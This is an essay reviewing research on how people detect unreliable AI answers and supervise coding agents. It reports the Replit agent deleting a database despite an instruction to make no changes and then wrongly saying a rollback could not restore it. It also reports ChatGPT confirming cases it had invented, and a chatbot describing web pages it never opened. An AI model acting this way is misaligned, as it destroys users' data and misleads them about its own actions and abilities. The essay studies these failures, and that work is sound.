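The tool, pick, gets about four candidate patterns from a language model and calculates which pieces of text some of them accept and others reject. It shows the user two of these texts at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each one. In an example with file paths, the user accepts "/a/a", "../a/" and "/a" and rejects "//". Those four decisions leave only one of the four candidates, because pick drops a candidate after two decisions contradict it.

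People judged regular expressions and rules about who may access a file or system significantly more accurately with pick than by inspecting the candidates. With a harder notation for describing how a system should behave over time, novices who used pick did as well as people trained in the notation. If the user's decisions rule out every candidate, the user learns that either none of them fits or the decisions were inconsistent. The displays of conflicting passages in the earlier experiments could not give this warning.

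This method requires software that can work out exactly where two candidates differ. That is possible for certain formal notations but not for two biographies or two pieces of medical advice. The principle may still apply to such texts, since people seem to judge a concrete consequence more easily than an abstract text.

### Errors that every output shares

All of these methods draw attention to differences, so they do not reveal an error that appears in every output. Displays that label agreement may make such errors more convincing. One participant in the image study said she felt "pretty secure" about the details that all the models agreed on. The researchers did not count missed errors, so the study does not show how many of those details were wrong.

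Cheng and colleagues studied this problem by taking the claims marked false in the biographies they had tested and checking by hand the tenth that had the most support from other texts. Annotators had mislabeled many claims that were true, which left 91 real errors from InstructGPT and 37 from ChatGPT. In 40 of the InstructGPT errors and six of the ChatGPT ones, the model had confused the subject with someone else. Others involved numbers, outdated facts or a guess at a better-known place. For example, InstructGPT stated that John Estes came from Nashville, but he was born in Ripley, a smaller town in the same state.

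More samples would not have solved this. For InstructGPT, three extra answers raised the AUROC above 0.80, and 20 raised it only to 0.86. For ChatGPT, the more capable model, 20 extra answers gave an AUROC of 0.76. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

HILDE addresses a similar problem in code. A model often has low uncertainty when it chooses a function that is popular but insecure, so highlighting only the points of high uncertainty would miss some of the worst flaws. HILDE therefore uses a second model to assess how much each alternative would matter, and gives more weight to important choices. This can expose a flaw even where the first model's uncertainty is low, but only if the safer option is among the first model's alternatives and the second model recognises the difference.

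Users' own knowledge can sometimes reveal errors that comparing outputs misses. One participant in the image study pointed out that a blind person holding a bottle can feel whether it is square or round. That person can therefore catch a mistake about its shape even if every model makes it.

### When comparison is worth the effort

Comparing answers by hand is tiring. Before building RELIC, Cheng and colleagues watched five people check answers by regenerating them. One said they could compare at most three answers, and would trust the model if those three agreed. The ten people who later tested RELIC said they would never deliberately ask an ordinary chatbot the same question several times to compare the replies. Comparing is even harder for people who use screen readers, because they have to listen to the descriptions one after another and remember each one. Thirteen of the 15 participants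 in the image study found the list of nine too much to process, and 11 ranked the summary first.

Software that compares outputs reduces how much users have to read but needs more computing. The image summary requires nine descriptions and further processing by another model, whereas an ordinary app produces one description. RELIC generates 20 extra answers and compares each claim with each of them. An InstructGPT biography contained 26 claims on average, which makes about 520 comparisons, although small models can do most of this work with little computing. Users also have to wait for the results, and the models that compare the answers can make mistakes.

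The earlier worked example, with 1,000 questions and 200 wrong answers, shows when this effort pays off. A user who asks every question twice finds 100 disagreements, and checking those in a reliable source exposes 50 errors. Each error found therefore costs 20 comparisons and two checks. A user who skips the comparison and checks answers at random finds one error in every five checks. If a comparison takes *c* minutes and a check takes *t* minutes, comparing first is quicker when

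$$20c + 2t < 5t, \quad \text{or} \quad t > 6.7c$$

If reading and comparing a second answer takes half a minute, comparing first saves time only when a proper check takes more than about three minutes and 20 seconds. If the user can look up a fact in one minute, doing so is quicker. If software compares the answers and shows only the conflicts, *c* falls to almost nothing, and comparing first saves time even when a proper check is much quicker. But a user who checks only the disagreements will never find the other 150 errors, where the two answers agree.

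Comparison is therefore most useful to people who can't easily check an answer themselves, as long as the outputs come from sources that make different mistakes and the display shows exactly where they conflict. Blind people who use image descriptions are a good example. Chen, Iyer and Pavel let participants try the system on images of their own choosing, and 14 of the 18 involved high stakes, including health, navigation and the path of an approaching tornado. In such cases, users have good reason to ask a sighted person when the descriptions conflict, but they can't safely skip that check just because the descriptions agree.

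## Experiments on confidence statements and highlighting

A simpler alternative to showing several outputs is to show one and signal how likely it is to be wrong, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a percentage, or colour on the doubtful words. These signals are worth adding only if people can't already judge an answer from how it is written.

### What people infer from an ordinary answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice exam questions (from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2) or to trivia questions (from a small version of GPT-4o). In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models normally gave.

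The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability that chatbots don't normally display. For exam questions, this confidence was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

They scored people and models on both calibration and discrimination. To measure calibration error, they sorted the estimates into bins of similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

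$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. They measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher estimate than a wrong one.

Suppose three imaginary readers judge the same ten answers, six of them right. If ties count as half, their scores are as follows.

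| Reader | Estimates | Calibration error | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 95% for the six right answers, 85% for the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Carla | 80% for five answers (four right), 40% for the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |

Ben's error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. He ranks the answers perfectly, but under Marvin's payoffs, where accepting an answer pays only if its chance of being right is above 80%, he would accept all ten and lose money on the four wrong ones. Anna would reject all ten, including the six right ones. People need discrimination to separate good answers from bad, and calibration to know where to set the cutoff for accepting them.

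The real results are in the next table. "Matched wording" refers to a second experiment, described below it.

| Measure | Judge | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration error | Model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| | People, ordinary explanation | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination | Model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
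| | People, ordinary explanation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the exam questions they mostly overestimated the models. The choice of questions may have added to the overestimate, because the researchers picked questions from every level of model confidence, which made the sets harder than usual. The small GPT-4o was right on 85% of a large trivia sample but on only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. That expectation doesn't explain why people struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones.

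In the second experiment, another 179 people saw replies that began with a confidence statement ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"), followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident in an answer when the statement expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, however: discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

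The researchers had varied the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects this confidence, they kept only the judgements where the two happened to match, and both scores improved for all three models. They chose the cut-off points between the three phrases to give the best scores on the same data, which slightly inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was still better than with ordinary explanations. But no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the study can't show whether people would learn to rely on such wording over time.

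Matched wording did not help people answer the exam questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The participants knew little about the subjects, and recognizing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone which option is correct.

### Hedging in the first person

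A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people in the US answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies taken from Microsoft's Copilot, which were right on four questions. In one of those groups, half the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

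| Group | Right answers overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly raised overall accuracy, but impersonal ones did not. Participants without AI scored highest, mainly because the AI was wrong half the time. The last two columns come from an exploratory analysis, but they separate overreliance from underreliance, which many studies do not.

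The gain is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the reply was wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by making people check. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of the others.

Random hedges also have drawbacks. In the impersonal group, accuracy was 15 points higher when wrong replies carried a hedge, but 12 points lower when right replies did. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same effects would reduce overall accuracy by about six points (0.8 × −11.7 + 0.2 × 15.2). More accurate systems therefore need hedges that fall mostly on wrong answers. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system to 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

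Small changes in how an AI words its confidence can greatly affect how much people rely on its answers. In the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those introduced by "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but chance is unlikely to explain a 32-point gap between two near-synonyms. Microsoft's advice page for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends first-person hedges. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

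### What a percentage means to its readers

People disagree about what a numeric confidence label measures, even though a number looks more precise than a phrase. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot with labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during their interviews.

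An 80% confidence statement could mean that the whole answer has an 80% chance of being right or that 80% of its facts are right. If the answer contains ten facts, there may be nothing to fix under the first meaning, but under the second the reader has to find two errors. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

Warren and colleagues then tested several kinds of sign on 5,151 people, with questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Signs of confidence and links to sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever sign they saw. In a separate survey of 1,000 US users, most said they verify answers at least sometimes, mainly by searching elsewhere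 or inspecting sources and less by using the AI's stated confidence.

### Which words to highlight

Highlighting can show which parts of an answer are uncertain. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that highlighting the words to which the model gave a low probability did not help programmers.

The researchers gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with flawed code from an OpenAI model and a ten-minute limit. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with low-probability words highlighted, and one with highlights on words that at least four of six other programmers had edited when asked to fix the same code. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

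| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability words | Words others had edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

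A low probability often means only that the model had several good options. A programmer can name a variable in dozens of ways, so any particular name is improbable, but that doesn't make it wrong. In one task, the probability method marked ordinary words such as "class", "if" and "return", which were correct. The edit-based method marked only the extra zero that caused the error. Similarly, when a chatbot could correctly write either "Queens" or "New York City", it gives each a lower probability than it would if only one were possible.

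The edit-based highlights were close to a best case because they came from people fixing the same code. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code, and would miss any mistake that programmers usually overlook. Highlights also can't mark missing code. The task with the extra zero had a second flaw, a missing special case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights on that task left it out, a similar share to the other groups, but they submitted their code sooner. Several programmers said they assumed unmarked code was correct.

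In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty in medical answers. They recruited 192 US graduates without medical jobs and showed them all the same eight difficult questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, a second saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, a third saw improbable words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

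| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score per step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading was meant as a warning, but it raised agreement by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong. The programmers' remarks suggest that this may be because readers take unmarked words as approved, and so see a text with a few red patches as mostly approved. Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this explanation.

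People who saw the diagram felt less sure of their final answers than those who saw no scores, yet they clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. They seem to have examined the scores instead of checking the facts. The researchers think the clear layout let people judge reliability without outside help, but it did not make their judgements more accurate.

### Telling users what to check and how

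Most of these signs leave readers to decide what to do about the doubt. *U-Lens*, a system built by Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), marks doubtful details in a long answer, ranks them, and explains how each might be wrong. It also suggests a next step, such as a web search for names, dates and other specific facts, or a follow-up question to the same model for a vague passage. Other options are to ask a different model, postpone the decision or drop the claim.

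Eighteen regular users each checked two answers before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They were allowed up to five checks per answer. For one answer they used *U-Lens*, and for the other they saw only a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence. Both displays used estimates from the same software.

With *U-Lens*, people finished in 22 minutes on average instead of 29. They wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on claims that turned out to be correct, compared with 1.75 when they had only labels, so the guidance clearly helped them choose what to check. It may also have improved their verdicts on the claims they checked, which were right 72.5% of the time, against 62.5% with labels, but with so few people that difference was not significant.

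Participants took the main suggestion in 43 of 90 checks, so they did not follow the advice blindly. One avoided asking the original model because it might just repeat that its answer was correct. Another said that getting the same claim from a model twice would not show that the claim was true, which is sound reasoning because models can repeat errors.

The drawback is again that people may miss errors in unmarked text. One participant said there was "no way" they would check an unmarked sentence, and others worried about missing errors there. The experiment did not measure how many errors people overlooked in unmarked passages. It also had no comparison group reading text without any signs, so it can't show whether *U-Lens* helped people catch more errors.

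### When the model's confidence is wrong

Sometimes a model's confidence scores are too high. Both exam models in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were overconfident, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest overconfident scores as one reason why their displays did not help. Suppose answers labeled 95% likely to be right are right only 70% of the time. Under Marvin's payoffs, a user who trusts the label would expect to earn three cents on average by accepting such an answer, but would actually lose two.

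Developers who know the true rate can calibrate such a label by changing it to 70%, but the new label doesn't help anyone tell which 30% of those answers are wrong. To do that, the score has to differ between right and wrong answers, and it often doesn't when errors are repeated.

In the earlier worked example, software that asked each question ten times and labelled unanimous answers "high confidence" would give that label to all 100 stubborn errors. A user who thinks the label means that someone has checked the answer will accept them all. If the same user then discovers one of these errors, they may come to trust the software too little. A participant in Warren and colleagues' interviews said that a confident wrong answer would probably make them stop using AI.

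### A score or several answers

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra seven times and Sydney three times. A display of "70%" next to "Canberra" is quick to read but leaves out Sydney. Showing both names gives the reader something specific to look up, and may remind some readers that they once learned Sydney isn't the capital. The two displays may use the same evidence, since software can calculate a score from those ten replies, as semantic entropy does.

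Reading several answers takes much longer than reading a score, as the blind participants who listened to nine descriptions found. A summary of the variations takes less time, but it is still longer than a score. Someone sorting through 200 answers would probably do better with scores, while someone checking the dose on one medicine label has good reason to look at the alternatives.

No known experiment tests the two approaches side by side. The closest evidence comes from interviews by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who showed the programmers in their study pictures of other designs. Most disliked a single score for the whole program, because they would still have to find the bug whether the score was 80% or 90%. One said they would throw the code away if the score was low. The programmers also saw little use in alternatives for single words, which they could fix faster by typing, but thought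 alternatives for whole lines or blocks would be more helpful. These opinions were based on pictures, and unlike readers of a biography, programmers can test what the AI writes by running it.

A direct test is needed because the experiments set different tasks. The participants who compared image descriptions only had to report anything unreliable, while those who saw scores for medical answers had to choose yes or no. In a fair test, researchers would generate ten replies to each question, show one group the percentage that agree and another group the conflicting claims, and give both groups the same time and access to a search engine. A third group could see a display like RELIC's, which combines the two.

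## Conversation records, field studies and incidents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and participants knew they were being observed. Records of real use show what people do with their own questions. But usually nobody has graded the answers, so it's hard to tell whether a user was right to accept one.

### What programmers expect a chatbot to do

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for mistaken expectations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had free access to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their transcripts. The chatbot could not open web pages, run programs or recall earlier conversations, so the researchers could treat a request to do so as a sign of a misconception,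 though some users may only have been testing the system.

They started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. Two language models picked out likely cases, a third suggested labels, and at least one researcher then read each candidate. After the team removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained. Of these, 450 contained at least one apparent misconception, and some contained more than one.

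| What the user seemed to expect the chatbot to do | Conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Read a web page or other online source | 221 |
| Calculate like a calculator or algebra program | 85 |
| Run code | 84 |
| Produce a picture, plot, sound or other non-text output | 62 |
| Remember an earlier conversation | 8 |
| Act on the user's own computer | 7 |
| Know about software newer than its training data | 6 |
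| Obey a command to clear the conversation | 5 |

The 450 conversations are about 4% of the ones the team started with. That is a minimum, because the screening models probably missed some cases, and a false belief shows up in a transcript only if it affects what the user types.

None of the eight misconceptions concerns variable answers. The researchers had considered looking for users who were surprised by them, but saw no clear evidence in a pilot sample of 500 conversations because few users repeated a prompt. This doesn't show that users understood the variation, since a person who expects the same answer every time has no reason to ask twice. The team also removed 76 duplicate or near-duplicate conversations from the later sample, some of them from people who had submitted the same prompt again. That made sense for counting different kinds of misconception, but those people would be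 especially relevant to a study of variable answers.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people correct a mistaken belief about a chatbot when they can see that belief fail. In the records, when users asked for a picture or other non-text output, the chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in 63% of the conversations. When they expected it to read a web page, it said this in only 25%, and in some of the others it described pages it had never opened. Of the internet addresses that had sent a request involving a web page, 18% sent another in a different conversation. No address repeated a request for a picture or other non-text output. Their explanation also fits the experiments with Marvin, where workers learned from seeing the result of each choice. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that people whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the chatbot.

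Some users caught errors by comparing two results. One asked for the number of parameters in a neural network, ran the counting script that the chatbot supplied, and got 6,565,536 instead of the 7,155,072 in the reply. Another user, apparently doing homework, received an answer of 0.6 kelvin for the Earth's temperature (the usual result is about 255) and moved on to the next problem. This user may have noticed the error and corrected it on paper, which the transcript would not show.

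### How students respond to bad answers

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, collected a year of ChatGPT history from 36 undergraduates at a US university, comprising 10,536 messages in 1,631 chats. They coded 1,882 messages by hand, used GPT-4o to label the full set, and checked samples of its labels. They also counted phrases, such as "that's wrong", that suggested a particular reaction.

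Students who received a bad answer often corrected it, rejected it or ordered the model to change it. In one long exchange about chemical engineering, a student who knew enough to check the work followed the derivation step by step and noticed that it left out the density. Other students already had an answer in mind and pushed the model towards it, as in "i said its A, so say that". The model's second answer is then not evidence that the answer is correct, because the student told the model what to write.

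Students rarely asked the chatbot directly about its reliability. The phrase "are you sure" appeared only six times, and the researchers found behaviour they classed as checking or calibrating trust in just 7 of the 36 students. Phrase counts miss doubts worded differently, and students also told the model when code failed or an explanation made no sense. Still, few seem to have used the chatbot to test how far they could trust it.

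Students often responded to an unreliable answer by ending the conversation. One who was looking for recent novels received a made-up title, "Floodlight", with a detailed synopsis. The student asked where to find the book, was told to try bookstores or libraries, asked one unrelated question and stopped. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a quiet loss of trust, but this student might equally have left to look for the book.

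The students never asked what the model was, which version they were using or whether it could browse the web. When it lost track of something, some said that it "forgot", which treats a technical limit as a human lapse. They scrutinized particular answers and seem to have managed without much of a structural mental model of it. The sample is small and the chats are from an older version of ChatGPT, but the study has the advantage that the students were doing their own work.

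### Complaints about unreliable answers

People who don't complain to a chatbot may still complain about it to other people. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the problems described in 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. The most common category was "Valid and Reliable", which covers systems that fail to work correctly over time.

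That category combines answers that are wrong with answers that keep changing, so it gives no rate for complaints about inconsistency alone. Even a separate count would be hard to interpret, because the researchers collected top-ranking posts, and a striking failure is more likely to attract votes than an ordinary good answer. A complaint that a chatbot "keeps changing its mind" could also describe harmless variation, a real error or an update. The complaints show that unreliable answers bother people outside the laboratory, but not how often those answers mislead anyone.

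### How supervision of agents changes with experience

More detailed records exist for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. Users can supervise an agent by approving each action in advance, interrupting it while it works, or checking the result.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked permission for every action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (everything the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

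Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The two trends fit together, because users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing permission and have to interrupt instead. The company also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that some of the change may only show people finding the setting they prefer, since approval was the default. People who found the agent unhelpful or careless may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the start.

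Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Claude assigned these reasons. If the shares were the same for experienced users, only about 3% of their turns would include an interruption for context or correction (0.09 × 0.32).

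Independent researchers found a similar amount of interruption but much more correction afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their records, most of them using Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about another 46% of turns, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

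This apparently close supervision did not guarantee safe code. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept, a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves. Users pushed back about equally often regardless of how much of the code the agent had written. They may be good at noticing when a program doesn't do what they asked but miss hidden security flaws. However, the sessions were not a controlled comparison, and people may give agents different kinds of projects from the ones they code themselves.

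### Skill or complacency

An experienced user might check less because they have learned which actions are safe, or because they have stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, three of which are harmful. A careful developer who rejects exactly those three and a careless one who rejects three at random would both have a 97% approval rate, but the careless developer would have only about a 9% chance of stopping even one harmful command.

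Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests in practice. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone can't show this, because approving 97% of requests is correct if 97% are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they do refuse some requests. But plans also raise questions of taste and purpose, so they may give people more to object to.

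Baumann and colleagues found that users kept a larger share of a coding agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, and they caution that this could mean either better code or less scrutiny. To tell which, researchers need to know which proposals were bad. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends testing reviewers with deliberately incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm, as well as recording how often and how quickly people approve proposals.

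Anthropic reports a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, and 110 got past both the testers and the checker.

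The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was promoting the feature that performed better. Testers who had approved 50 requests by then may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Even so, 13.6% is a very low refusal rate for an obvious danger, and the decline within a session fits what the company calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

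Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't, possibly because they use agents more heavily and so hear about more incidents.

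Reviewing code while ignoring permission requests can be reasonable, because reading code is the better way to find a bug. But reviewing code does not protect against a command that deletes data or sends a password elsewhere, since the damage may never appear in the code.

The evidence on permission requests therefore suggests habit more than skill. It is still unclear whether the same is true of interruptions, since nobody seems to have planted an error in a long-running task to see whether experienced users stop the task more often than beginners do. Later logs will be even harder to interpret, because on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. A drop in manual approvals after that date may be due to the new default rather than to anything users have learned.

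### Asking ChatGPT whether its cases were real

Logs show typical behaviour but rarely the reasons for it. After a serious failure, the people involved may have to explain themselves, sometimes under oath. In March 2023, lawyers in Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, gave a New York federal court a document that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel's June 2023 decision, which fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, records how it happened.

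Steven Schwartz, who did the research, told the judge he had falsely assumed that ChatGPT was like a "super search engine". He had looked for the full text of one of the cases, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and couldn't find it, but he cited it anyway because he didn't believe the site could make up a whole case. A failed search is a strong warning to someone who knows that a chatbot generates text, but to someone who thinks it retrieves documents, as many people in the polls do, it suggests that the document is hard to find.

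Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it replied that it was. He asked for its source, and then whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them in legal databases. His mistaken belief led him to check the cases with ChatGPT itself, but its confirmation was not independent evidence because it produced each reply from a conversation that already contained its invented cases. Even a fresh chat might have repeated the error. Looking up every case in one of the databases that ChatGPT named would have shown whether the cases existed.

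The questions and replies are on record, and Schwartz admitted the failed search. His beliefs at the time are less certain, because the evidence is his own testimony and he was facing a penalty. The judge did not accept all of it. Schwartz had first stated that ChatGPT supplemented his research, when it had been his only source for the invented cases, and the judge concluded that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. The case is good evidence of how a person can misuse a chatbot by asking it to check its own answers, but not of how much of the failure came from an honest misunderstanding.

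Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. By late 2025 it listed several hundred decisions from around the world, covering only filings that someone noticed and a court discussed. The Mata case was widely reported, so many of the lawyers who filed later had presumably heard that chatbots can invent cases. This suggests that knowing about the risk in general doesn't always lead people to check a particular citation.

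### The Replit agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about his progress on X. He reported that the agent had deleted the application's database, although he had told it to make no more changes. He posted screenshots in which the agent admitted the deletion.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said users could restore a project from backups. He also announced changes to keep agents away from live databases.

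Lemkin's posts suggest that he believed what the agent told him about the platform's capabilities. If so, the belief discouraged him from trying the rollback at once, which was the obvious way to check the claim. The agent had just described the deletion correctly and in detail, so its next statement may have seemed equally well founded. But the agent could confirm that the data was missing by querying the database. To say whether the data could be recovered, it needed correct information about Replit's backup system, which an agent can lack even when it has access to the database.

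The deletion and the successful recovery are well documented, because the customer and the company agree on them. The evidence for the agent's false statement about the rollback comes from Lemkin's posts. It is unclear how long the statement delayed him or why the agent produced it. In the screenshots, the agent said it had deleted the data because it "panicked". This explanation is also generated text, so treating it as a report of the cause is the same mistake as relying on the agent's statement about backups.

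Lemkin and Schwartz each asked the system they were using about itself. O'Brien and colleagues found less serious cases in WildChat, where some users asked the chatbot whether it could run code or make pictures and sometimes got a false answer. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that designers show a tool's abilities outside the conversation, for example with icons or a list of features. A visible "restore" button with the date of the last database backup would have given Lemkin better evidence than any reply from the agent.

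### A faulty model or a run of bad luck

In the court case and the Replit incident, a single check would have exposed the error. It's much harder to tell whether a model has become worse, because even an unchanged model sometimes gives several bad answers in a row.

In early August 2025, some users complained that answers from Anthropic's Claude models were getting worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), early reports were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. The company started investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models. It announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved the incident on 17 September.

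One fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Another fault sometimes made the sampling software drop the most probable token before the draw. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, dropping Canberra would raise the chance of Sydney from 26% to 88%. A user who read "Sydney" could not tell this fault from an unlucky but normal draw.

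One person can learn little from their own experience about whether a model has become less accurate. Suppose a user asks 20 questions a day and the model is right 80% of the time. By chance alone, the user will get 13 or fewer right answers on about one day in 12. If a fault lowers the model's accuracy to 70%, this will happen on about two days in five, but a single bad day is still weak evidence of a fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the user would need about 300 questions with known answers before the change and another 300 after it.

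The company has far more data, but complaints about chance bad days can still hide a real fault. If 100,000 people use the unchanged model in this way, about 8,700 of them will have a bad day on any given day, and some will complain. A fault that affects fewer than 1% of requests adds only a few more complaints. Complaints also have other causes, such as harder questions or a rumour that the model has become worse.

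Users and Anthropic could both be mistaken here. Some users evidently suspected that Anthropic was saving money at busy times, since the company denies in its postmortem that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That denial is compatible with the finding by Thinking Machines that server load can change an answer, because a different answer need not be a worse one. Anthropic at first had no clear reason to treat the complaints as more than ordinary variation, which probably delayed its investigation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

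Only the company's own account documents the faults and their dates. Any claim that a fault caused a particular bad answer is an inference. Even during the worst hour, most requests to Sonnet 4 went to the right server, so some users who blamed a fault for a bad answer must have been seeing the model's ordinary variation.

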